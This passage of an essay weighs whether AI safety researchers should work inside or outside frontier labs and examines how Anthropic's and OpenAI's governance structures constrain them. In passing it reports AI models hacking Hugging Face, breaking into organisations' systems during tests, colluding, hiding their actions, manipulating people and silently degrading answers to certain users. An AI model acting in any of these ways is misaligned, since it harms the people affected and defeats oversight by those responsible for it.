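Still, a commenter on Shlegeris's essay who has talked to many people leaving AI companies wrote that they should usually stay if the company has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. The commenter made an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to put sensible safeguards in place that one more adds much less. The comment also said that most of those who left other companies had found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. So even if the ten would do a great deal of good, a careless company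 may have trouble keeping them.

### Safety staff wherever companies use AI

Delcourt, who works in security at a software company, would spread specialists much further. He argues that every organisation that uses AI, such as a bank or a hospital, needs its own staff responsible for making that AI safe. He uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that a lab can finish making a model safe before releasing it. Many failures become possible only when a company connects a model to real data and gives it permission to act. For instance, an attacker might hijack a bank's AI agent and misuse its access to customers' accounts. The lab that trained the model doesn't decide how much access the bank allows.

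Delcourt draws on industries that have faced the same question. In cloud computing, the provider secures the infrastructure and customers secure what they put on it. Aviation rules require airlines and maintenance firms to have their own safety-management staff, even though Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. His closest parallel is from finance. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance (SR 11-7) that makes a bank responsible for the risk that a quantitative model is wrong or misused, even if the bank bought the model. The people who own the model, a separate validation team and the internal auditors must each check it, and the checks grow stricter the more the bank relies on it. Like a bank's model, a chatbot can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another.

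These comparisons make a good case that companies using AI need safety staff, but they do not show that the labs need fewer, since an airline's safety manager cannot redesign a wing. In an earlier version of the essay, *The factory gate fallacy*, Delcourt concedes that the rival view is only that "the marginal deep specialist is better placed at a lab". He also accepts that mechanistic interpretability needs access to a model's internals. He calls work at the labs indispensable for catastrophic risks, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, because no customer's precautions could undo the damage. A researcher worried mainly about catastrophe can agree with nearly all of his argument and still go to a lab. The argument is more persuasive for people who know security or auditing, whose skills suit a bank at least as well as a lab.

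Delcourt's claim that there are enough safety researchers to spread across companies is weaker. He notes that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and infers that the field lacks paid posts rather than talent. A low acceptance rate shows that many people want to do the work, but those turned away may not be able to do it well. Delcourt's own field, security, is also a reason for caution, because companies employ roughly one security specialist per hundred staff and he calls the results dissatisfying.

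Most of the jobs Delcourt has in mind, however, would not need a research scientist. For a product that affects fewer than 1,000 people a week, he proposes one part-time owner with the authority to halt it, which is more than Shlegeris's ten people would have.

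## The case for working outside the labs

People advise safety researchers to work outside the labs for one of two reasons. Some think researchers do more good at an outside evaluator, a university or a government body, a view they can hold while still being glad that others stay inside. Others think safety work inside a lab does more harm than good, so researchers should leave even if no outside organisation has a job for them. Joe Benton, who made one of the fullest recent cases for outside work, does not ask his former colleagues to follow him.

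### Benton and Engels leave for METR

Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic until late August 2026, when he left to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company, including Anthropic, to put too little into safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. He thinks Anthropic's incidents were less severe partly because of luck. If he is right, a specialist who moves from a careless lab to a careful one will still work under the same competitive pressure.

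Benton writes that many of his friends at AI companies feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their company's place if it stops, but they may take part in enormous harm if it continues. He proposes that the companies restrain themselves together. He would consider it a win just to keep progress at its present pace, and he is optimistic that engineers can build the technical means to do so. However, an agreement to slow down could expose the companies to antitrust claims, and politicians lack the will to act.

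He chose METR because he doubts that politicians will support restraint while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. At present, he writes, a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are gaining ability and how close they are to building models that improve themselves. He also wants stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent assessors to check that companies meet them. He hopes his work at METR will show that such checks are possible. This is a strong reason to work outside the labs, because even an honest Anthropic employee cannot be an independent judge of Anthropic.

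Josh Engels made a similar move from Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. According to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he enjoyed the job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build smarter successors. He pointed to reports of models colluding with one another, breaking into companies, hiding what they had done and manipulating people. He does not think any single incident was especially dangerous, but he thinks models that behave this way are not safe enough to build the next ones.

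At METR, Engels plans to study how misalignment arises in training, test whether existing safeguards are adequate, and examine whether the industry is on track to solve the problem. He could probably have done the first two at DeepMind, perhaps with more computing power. But a company is much less likely to let an employee publish a frank assessment of the industry, and Carlini had already found it hard to publish research on models' flaws at DeepMind. Benton and Engels both gave interviews to NBC News, and International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that they called for more openness about incidents involving advanced AI.

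Some evidence suggests that outside review changes what a company finds. Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company reviewed more transcripts and found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have found the fourth case anyway, but it had missed it for seven months. However, Anthropic's own staff found the case in records they controlled, so METR still depended on people inside the company being willing to look.

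### What outsiders lack

An evaluator can study only what a company lets it see. Amodei's promise of employee-like access would remove much of this restriction for METR's work on Anthropic. But a company can withdraw voluntary access, and it would be most tempted to do so when the evaluator found something damaging. The promise also would not help a university researcher who has no agreement with the company.

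Pay is another obstacle, because a lab can offer shares that may become very valuable and a non-profit or university has nothing comparable. This evidently did not stop Benton or Engels, but it probably limits how many people follow them. Outside organisations also need donors, and some of the most likely donors made their money at Anthropic.

Computing power is harder to replace. In July 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, noted in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that universities can barely get access to systems built on their own research. Researchers, he wrote, "should not have to choose between independence and relevance". He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for a "research commons", where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing, the latest models and support staff.

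Konwinski cites a policy that Anthropic had recently adopted and then reversed after criticism. It allowed Claude to silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing system. He objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. The policy also raises a practical problem for outside safety research, which Konwinski does not mention. Researchers who study a model through its public version cannot be sure they are seeing its normal behaviour if the company may change that behaviour without notice.

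His model for the commons is the early internet, which its designers kept open to anyone who wanted to build on it. The comparison is weak on cost, because adopting an internet protocol was cheap, whereas a commons would have to pay for new chips every year. Konwinski concedes that it would not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to ideas the labs overlook. By Amodei's figures for spending growth, though, the commons would soon be training models well behind the frontier. Unless companies lent it their own models, it would then be of little use for research that needs the strongest ones.

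Konwinski's and Benton's aims also conflict. Konwinski hopes for breakthroughs that include new model architectures, which would be capabilities research, and an open commons would presumably publish them. Benton wants progress no faster than it is now. Konwinski takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but he thinks safety comes from many people finding and correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation. That approach works for flaws that engineers can fix once they know about them, but much less well for knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen. A commons that did only safety research would avoid most of this conflict, but Konwinski does not propose that.

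### Whether safety work inside a lab does harm

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, gives four reasons for the stronger claim:

- Engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and safety researchers cannot invent general methods of containing them fast enough to catch up.
- Safety research helps the company build and sell more capable models, and research on a dangerous ability can give colleagues the idea of developing it.
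- Companies change under competitive pressure. Managers can tell a safety researcher to do other work or leave, and long hours among people on the same payroll are bad for the researcher's judgement.
- Safety-washing helps a company recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

If the first reason is correct, safety research at a lab is futile but not necessarily harmful. Constitutional AI is a clear example of the second, though how much such work speeds up the field is unknown. Ellen gives no example of research on a danger leading colleagues to build the dangerous thing. On competitive pressure, Ellen mentions DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. These examples show that companies change course, but not that their safety researchers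 ended up doing harm.

The point about recruitment has gained some support since. *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious. Anthropic's reputation for safety therefore helped it hire at least one person to do capabilities research. But he had been doing the same kind of work at OpenAI, so the move changed which company benefited and may not have sped up the field at all.

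Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, makes a similar accusation in a post addressed to its employees. He says OpenAI once attracted talented people with its non-profit structure and Anthropic now attracts them with its language about safety, while lobbying against regulation and, "for the most part", failing to support SB 1047. The claim about SB 1047 depends on what counts as support. A critic can fairly call Anthropic's response to the bill late and lukewarm, but it was not opposition. The company asked for changes, and after legislators had made some of them, Amodei wrote to California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

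The most common reply to Ellen is that somebody else would take the job. One reader rejected the claim that work inside a lab is harmful, arguing that a specialist who turns down a post leaves it to someone less skilled and less concerned about safety. The lab would still advertise its safety work, only slightly less effectively, and would have fewer people inside trying to persuade the rest that the danger is real. But the same reader thought that funding to do safety research elsewhere would probably be "better yet".

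Ellen replied that people should think about the decision collectively. If a whole community stopped recommending jobs at the labs, the public would take it as a sign that something was wrong, and Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. This would make the labs look worse, but it would also leave the most dangerous models in the care of less able people. That would be a serious drawback if the labs carried on regardless, as Karnofsky expects they would.

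The case for staying at a lab is also weaker when an equally good candidate is available, because the lab loses little if someone leaves. Comparing Benton's two jobs would require estimating how much better he is than his likely successor at Anthropic, and than the next person METR could have hired. Anthropic has a much larger safety staff than METR and plenty of applicants, so the move was probably a good one even if his work at Anthropic was useful.

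Ellen also criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that lists jobs at AI companies. Its representative answered that working at a lab can be the best step for some readers, even outside safety roles. In its guidance, the charity urges "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen objected that people can click through to an advertisement without reading the guidance. She seems to be right, and the problem would be easy to fix. Another reader asked whether the charity's recommendations improve the labs' reputations. They probably do, and the charity should count that as a drawback even if it is right that some readers should take the jobs.

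Specialists who stay inside also need to win arguments, and Alex Turner's experience at Google DeepMind is discouraging. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes his campaign to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and drew up a framework, which he says was never evaluated. Google signed the deal, and Hassabis insisted afterwards that the company's AI principles had not changed. One defeat does not show that insiders never succeed, but a safety specialist who wanted to stop a profitable release would face the same difficulty, since the company would again be giving up something valuable.

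### Coxon's resignation and the race

On 8 September 2026 Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and was not a safety specialist. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", and said he was leaving the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he called on other employees to rethink their work.

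According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they are under. He did not accuse them of faking it. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He offered little evidence of misconduct at Anthropic, but he resigned two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. He also criticised OpenAI, in which he still owned shares.

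Coxon's case is stronger for people who do his kind of work than for safety specialists. Someone who makes models more capable adds directly to the speed he objects to, and has to justify the work by some indirect benefit, such as keeping a careful company in front. A safety specialist can accept everything he wrote about the race and still think the models need better safeguards while it lasts.

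Coxon thinks Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. Anthropic had given a similar reason in February when, The Straits Times reports, it removed a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks. It argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate.

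Shaya Zarkesh, who also resigned, argued in a letter late in 2026 that the belief that one has to stay ahead had sped up the race and hindered cooperation. This is the opposite of Karnofsky's view that Anthropic's withdrawal would slow things down only slightly. Zarkesh's argument is plausible, because if two labs each think the other is reckless, each hurries and then takes the other's hurry as proof. But only the conduct of Anthropic's rivals can show how strong this effect has been.

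The argument is older than these resignations. In 2024, 80,000 Hours suggested that moving faster might keep less cautious projects out of the field, and Ellen pointed out that staff at three competing labs could all be telling themselves the same thing. *Safety Conscious Researchers should leave Anthropic* (Deogin, 2025) makes the point as an April Fools' joke. It urges worried employees to found another safety-minded lab and build powerful AI before the less safe labs do, and jokingly claims that nobody has ever tried this.

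Coxon's colleagues did not dispute how dangerous the technology is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had been Benton's manager, replied that "Jacob is correct here", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. He put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superhuman system obey its creators. He considered the risk from current models low. Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger but disagrees about what to do, and he stayed at Anthropic. If everyone there who shared their fears left, people who worry less would decide what the company builds and releases.

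A resignation can draw enormous attention to a warning. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, put the figure at 159 million soon afterwards. Newton also wrote that a subject the mainstream had largely dismissed as fantasy was moving to the centre of conversation. It may have helped that Coxon built models for a living and gave up money to leave. One of Ellen's readers had predicted that people would find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a safety researcher, whose job is to worry.

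But people who viewed Coxon's post were not necessarily persuaded by it. Its timing probably mattered as much as its content, because people had other reasons to pay attention that week. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted over the summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. In July, more than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, had asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, and in August OpenAI had stopped training its latest models for two weeks. Resignations with public warnings were not new either. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described departures from Anthropic and OpenAI in February, and Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman noted in *'Gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic itself began with a departure.

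It is just as hard to say what the post led other people to do. Benton writes that it made him want to explain his departure sooner, but he and Engels had already left. Bilal Chughtai announced his resignation from DeepMind's safety team within days of Coxon's, citing the Hugging Face attack and the slow progress of alignment research. Amodei published his call to pace the frontier four days after Coxon resigned, but he had backed a coordinated slowdown in July.

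In Deogin's joke, the author is "highly confident" that governments would act decisively if researchers publicly quit over safety and put the chance of doom above 10 per cent. Researchers had done both by the second week of September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States created a federal regulator, but no federal law yet regulated AI models.

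## Whether legal structure can hold a lab to its mission

Without a federal law to enforce them, a lab's promises depend heavily on the rules its founders wrote into its legal structure. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, and each has a second body above it meant to protect the mission. As far as the public knows, neither body has used its powers to stop a profitable product. The evidence therefore comes mostly from legal documents and from one crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when a board with full legal authority dismissed the chief executive and then had to take him back.

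### What directors must weigh

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors and can remove or sue them. When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it observed that this pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against both the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public purpose in its charter. The law does not prescribe how much weight each should get.

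This freedom matters most when someone offers a very high price for the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so far above what Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

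Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, requires them to own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, so about 24,000 shares would be enough. Many investment funds own more than that.

Winning a suit would be much harder. Under the Delaware statute, directors have done their duty if they made an informed decision, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. A board could probably meet that standard by discussing a model's dangers carefully and then releasing it anyway. Directors also owe the public no duty merely because the company has a public purpose. Someone harmed by a model might be able to claim damages under other laws, but could not sue to make the directors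 keep to the mission.

The law mainly protects directors who put the mission ahead of profit, and has few consequences for those who put profit first. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the public benefit form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it, and gave this as its reason for creating the Trust.

There is also little precedent. The few publicly traded public benefit corporations, including the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

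### Who votes on what at Anthropic

In its October 2026 registration statement, Anthropic set out five classes of common stock. Two of them consist of a single share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
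| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven board seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, confirmed from the final prospectus that this division remained in place after the offering. The founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent majority to fill the whole board, because the Trust chooses the other four directors.

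Amazon and Google together owned 28 per cent of Anthropic after the offering, not counting the underwriters' extra shares, and have no general vote. If either sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A, but the buyer splits the same 49.9 per cent with everyone else. Large investors can still put pressure on Anthropic through their contracts with it, but they cannot vote its directors out.

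### The Trust and its trustees

The Trust is a purpose trust, which has no individual beneficiaries and exists to achieve an aim, in this case the same aim as Anthropic's. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Since February 2026 they have had the right to elect four of seven.

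The Trust also gets advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions transfers of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares. Notice doesn't let the Trust veto these actions, but it gives the Trust time to object through the directors it chose.

In October 2026 the Trust had four members and an empty fifth seat. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, gives their backgrounds:

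- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, works in global health. He heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at GiveWell, which rates charities.
- Richard Fontaine works on national security, as head of a think tank called the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, an economist, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported his appointment days before Anthropic filed.

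Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Turnover has still been high. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, and only Shah remains. Anthropic announced the departures of Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, joined. By October, Cuéllar was no longer listed as a trustee either.

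*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the Trust can stop company decisions, which is mostly too strong. However, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) found that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sometimes requires the Trust's approval. If the company wants to go ahead mainly on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. The Trust can therefore veto a decision based on this tempting argument, but its veto depends on a policy that Anthropic has rewritten before.

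### The seat that employees may decide

The Trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks, because one of the four belongs to a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, if the Trust wants to appoint this director, or remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of the employees.

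This is presumably one of the limited matters for which Class E shares exist. An employee who joins a competitor loses these shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq classes the company as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The committee can reject the Trust's choice of director, so the Trust's power over the board allows a founder to help block that choice.

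The Trust can fill three seats without anyone's agreement, and the founders can fill three. In a serious dispute between them, the designated director would have the deciding vote, and the employees could end up choosing that director. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He was probably thinking largely of the designated seat. To overrule the Trust this way, the founders would need the committee to refuse the Trust's choice and the employees to side with them.

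The Trust has also been slow to use its power. Jay Kreps resigned from the board in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. During those months the Trust had chosen only three of the six serving directors. Investors had elected the other three, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, loops notes, the chief executive could break a tie. So for about five months, Dario Amodei could have decided any vote that split the board between the Trust's directors and the rest.

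### Three tests of the founders' share

The founders could pass a proposal even if every public shareholder voted against it, by at least 50.1 per cent to 49.9. Their actual margin would be wider, because each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities by permanent proxy. Selling more stock to the public would not let opponents win, since all Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the vote. Anthropic warns investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Investors therefore cannot force the founders to pursue faster profits, or stop them if they think the founders have become reckless. In the latter case, they would have to hope that the Trust's directors agreed with them.

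When no majority of the founders can agree how to vote the Class F share, the Class A holders, including the public, decide the outcome. The Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 70 per cent of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 70 per cent of the founders' 50.1 points also go to it, and it passes with 70 per cent of the total.

The seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote. A deadlock would require an abstention, a choice among several options, or a departure that leaves an even number. This seems unlikely soon, because the founders have worked together for many years and left OpenAI as a group. But they might split over a question like whether to halt development, and public investors would then decide the general vote.

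In the last case, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds their share, and the share lapses after 90 days. Before then, control can become very concentrated. With three founders left, two could direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

Once the share has lapsed, Class A holders elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose. The board's three groups of directors serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor would probably need more than one annual meeting to replace those three. The Trust keeps its Class T share, which does not expire. If founders leave gradually over decades, power passes from the people who built the company to a committee that appoints its own members. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust will then run Anthropic. If even the Class T share disappeared, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but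 enforcement would be as weak as at any other public benefit corporation.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Critics have complained for years that nobody could check the Trust's powers. Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the thresholds. AI Lab Watch replied, reasonably, that the company had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. On 7 October, loops was still asking for the trust agreement and a related voting agreement.

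Anthropic filed the trust agreement publicly on 26 October. This answers much of the complaint about secrecy, but the filing came more than three years late and only when Anthropic wanted to sell shares. Outside investors would now presumably need the founders' help to overturn the Trust by a general vote. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) says any change to the structure would be very difficult because several parties have to agree.

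Publication also revealed how few people can enforce the agreement. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can. According to Sharma, other shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a full year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, a stake of that size would cost roughly $100 billion. Amazon and Google would not qualify through their Class N shares, which carry no votes. If the trustees neglected their job and the founders let them, it is hard to see who would sue.

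Critics also question the trustees' knowledge of AI safety. Anthropic says it intends the Trust to include expertise in the field, but none of the four current trustees has made a career in it. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was one of the original trustees but has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board does not supply the missing expertise, since in October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

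The trustees' main task is to choose good directors, and they do not need to evaluate models themselves. Bernanke has run an institution that has to make unpopular decisions under pressure, and such experience is scarcer among AI researchers. But trustees deciding whether to replace a director over safety have to know whether management is playing down a danger. Without a specialist among them, they depend on Anthropic's staff or an outside evaluator for that information. The empty fifth seat would be an obvious place for a specialist.

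Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also said he had seen no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make that decision. Sharma wants companies to specify who can impose a pause, who can override it, and what happens to a manager who ignores it. Anthropic's public purpose is too broad to settle these questions, and almost any release could count as responsible development under it.

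Anthropic replies, in part, that its critics expect the wrong thing from the Trust. In 2023 it wrote that commercial success and public benefit usually go together, because revenue pays for safety research on powerful models. It expected the Trust to deal with extreme events and to give leaders a reason to evaluate catastrophic risks carefully rather than rush to market, but not to intervene in ordinary business. The company also called the design an experiment that it was "not yet ready to hold … out as an example to emulate".

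Anthropic defends the founders' share in the filing by arguing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people, but the Trust was supposed to give the public some protection if the founders turned out to be wrong.

### OpenAI's board gives way

In 2023 OpenAI seemed to have a stronger safeguard. A non-profit controlled its commercial business, and the non-profit's directors did not answer to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

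OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep him out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

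The employees decided the outcome even though they had no vote. Without its researchers, a frontier lab is left mostly with rented computers and models that will soon be out of date, so staff who can leave together have power that no charter gives them. In this case the threat to leave was believable because Microsoft could afford to employ all of them and already had the computers they would need.

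Employees' power to leave together does not necessarily serve safety. OpenAI's employees had money at stake, because Altman's removal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The directors had also not asked them to support a particular safety decision. An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over the safety of OpenAI's products. The directors also explained themselves badly, and a board that gave its staff clear evidence of danger might do better. Still, a mass departure would damage a company just as much whatever the board's reason for provoking it.

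The Trust would face the same difficulty at Anthropic. If its directors dismissed Dario Amodei for releasing a model too early, and most of the researchers followed him to a competitor, the same people would go on building the same kind of model under weaker rules. The directors would therefore probably act only if they expected many employees to agree with them.

Employees could also use the threat against leaders who abandoned the mission. This is one of the better arguments for gathering safety researchers in one lab, since Coxon resigned alone and Anthropic could carry on without him. But safety specialists are a minority of the staff, and a company can train its next model without most of them, at least for a while. To frighten management, they would need capabilities researchers to join them, many of whom own shares in Anthropic and would lose money from the pause they were demanding.

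### OpenAI after the 2025 recapitalisation

After the crisis, OpenAI's leaders began changing its structure. Earlier versions of their plan would have left the non-profit mainly handing out charitable grants, with little control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, reviewed the change, and the version OpenAI completed in October 2025 let the non-profit keep more of its power. The commercial business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the corporation's shares and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

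OpenAI also signed a memorandum about safety with California's attorney general. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, much as at Anthropic.

On paper, OpenAI's structure is stronger than Anthropic's. The Foundation controls all the board seats, while the Trust controls at most four, and OpenAI has explicitly empowered a named committee to stop a release. OpenAI also made its commitments to a public official, who has no shares to protect and can complain without holding a $100 billion stake.

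Anthropic's structure keeps its overseers more separate from the business than OpenAI's does, partly because Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation's wealth also depends largely on OpenAI's value, so a decision to halt an important model could cost it a great deal of money for its charitable work.

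OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board as a non-voting observer. His appointment gives the Foundation the kind of technical safety expertise that Anthropic's Trust now lacks. It does not change the balance of votes on the commercial board, and the Foundation's majority would have to be willing to use its power against colleagues.

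The settlement may not last. A commentator whom Fortune interviewed in June said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". His warning is plausible because OpenAI has already replaced its structure once, though the attorneys general would have to agree to the change.

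### What is known of Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence has disclosed much less than Anthropic or OpenAI. It has not filed to sell shares to the public, so it has no prospectus. It does not appear to have announced any counterpart to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the OpenAI Foundation, or to have explained who elects its board. Sutskever took over as chief executive when Gross left in 2025.

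The company says on its website that its business model keeps its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Because it has no products, it has no customers waiting for a release and no sales targets to meet, which may well protect it better than a charter would. But this protection lasts only as long as its investors are willing to wait. The public record does not show whether they could make Sutskever build a product if they wanted one.

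## Whether investors' money changes the mission

Investors cannot vote Anthropic's leaders out, but the company depends on their money to pay for its computers. That money could still change what the company does, because an investor might attach conditions to it or the company might take on bills that it can pay only by selling more. Safe Superintelligence hoped to avoid the second danger by selling nothing.

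### From worried donors to the stock market

Anthropic's first backers included several people who feared what AI might do. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had for years funded research on the dangers of AI, led the first round of investment in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested early. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the foundation where Karnofsky and Carlsmith used to work. The largest investor in 2022 was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He was then a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

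The table leaves out some smaller rounds.

| When | Main backers | Amount | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
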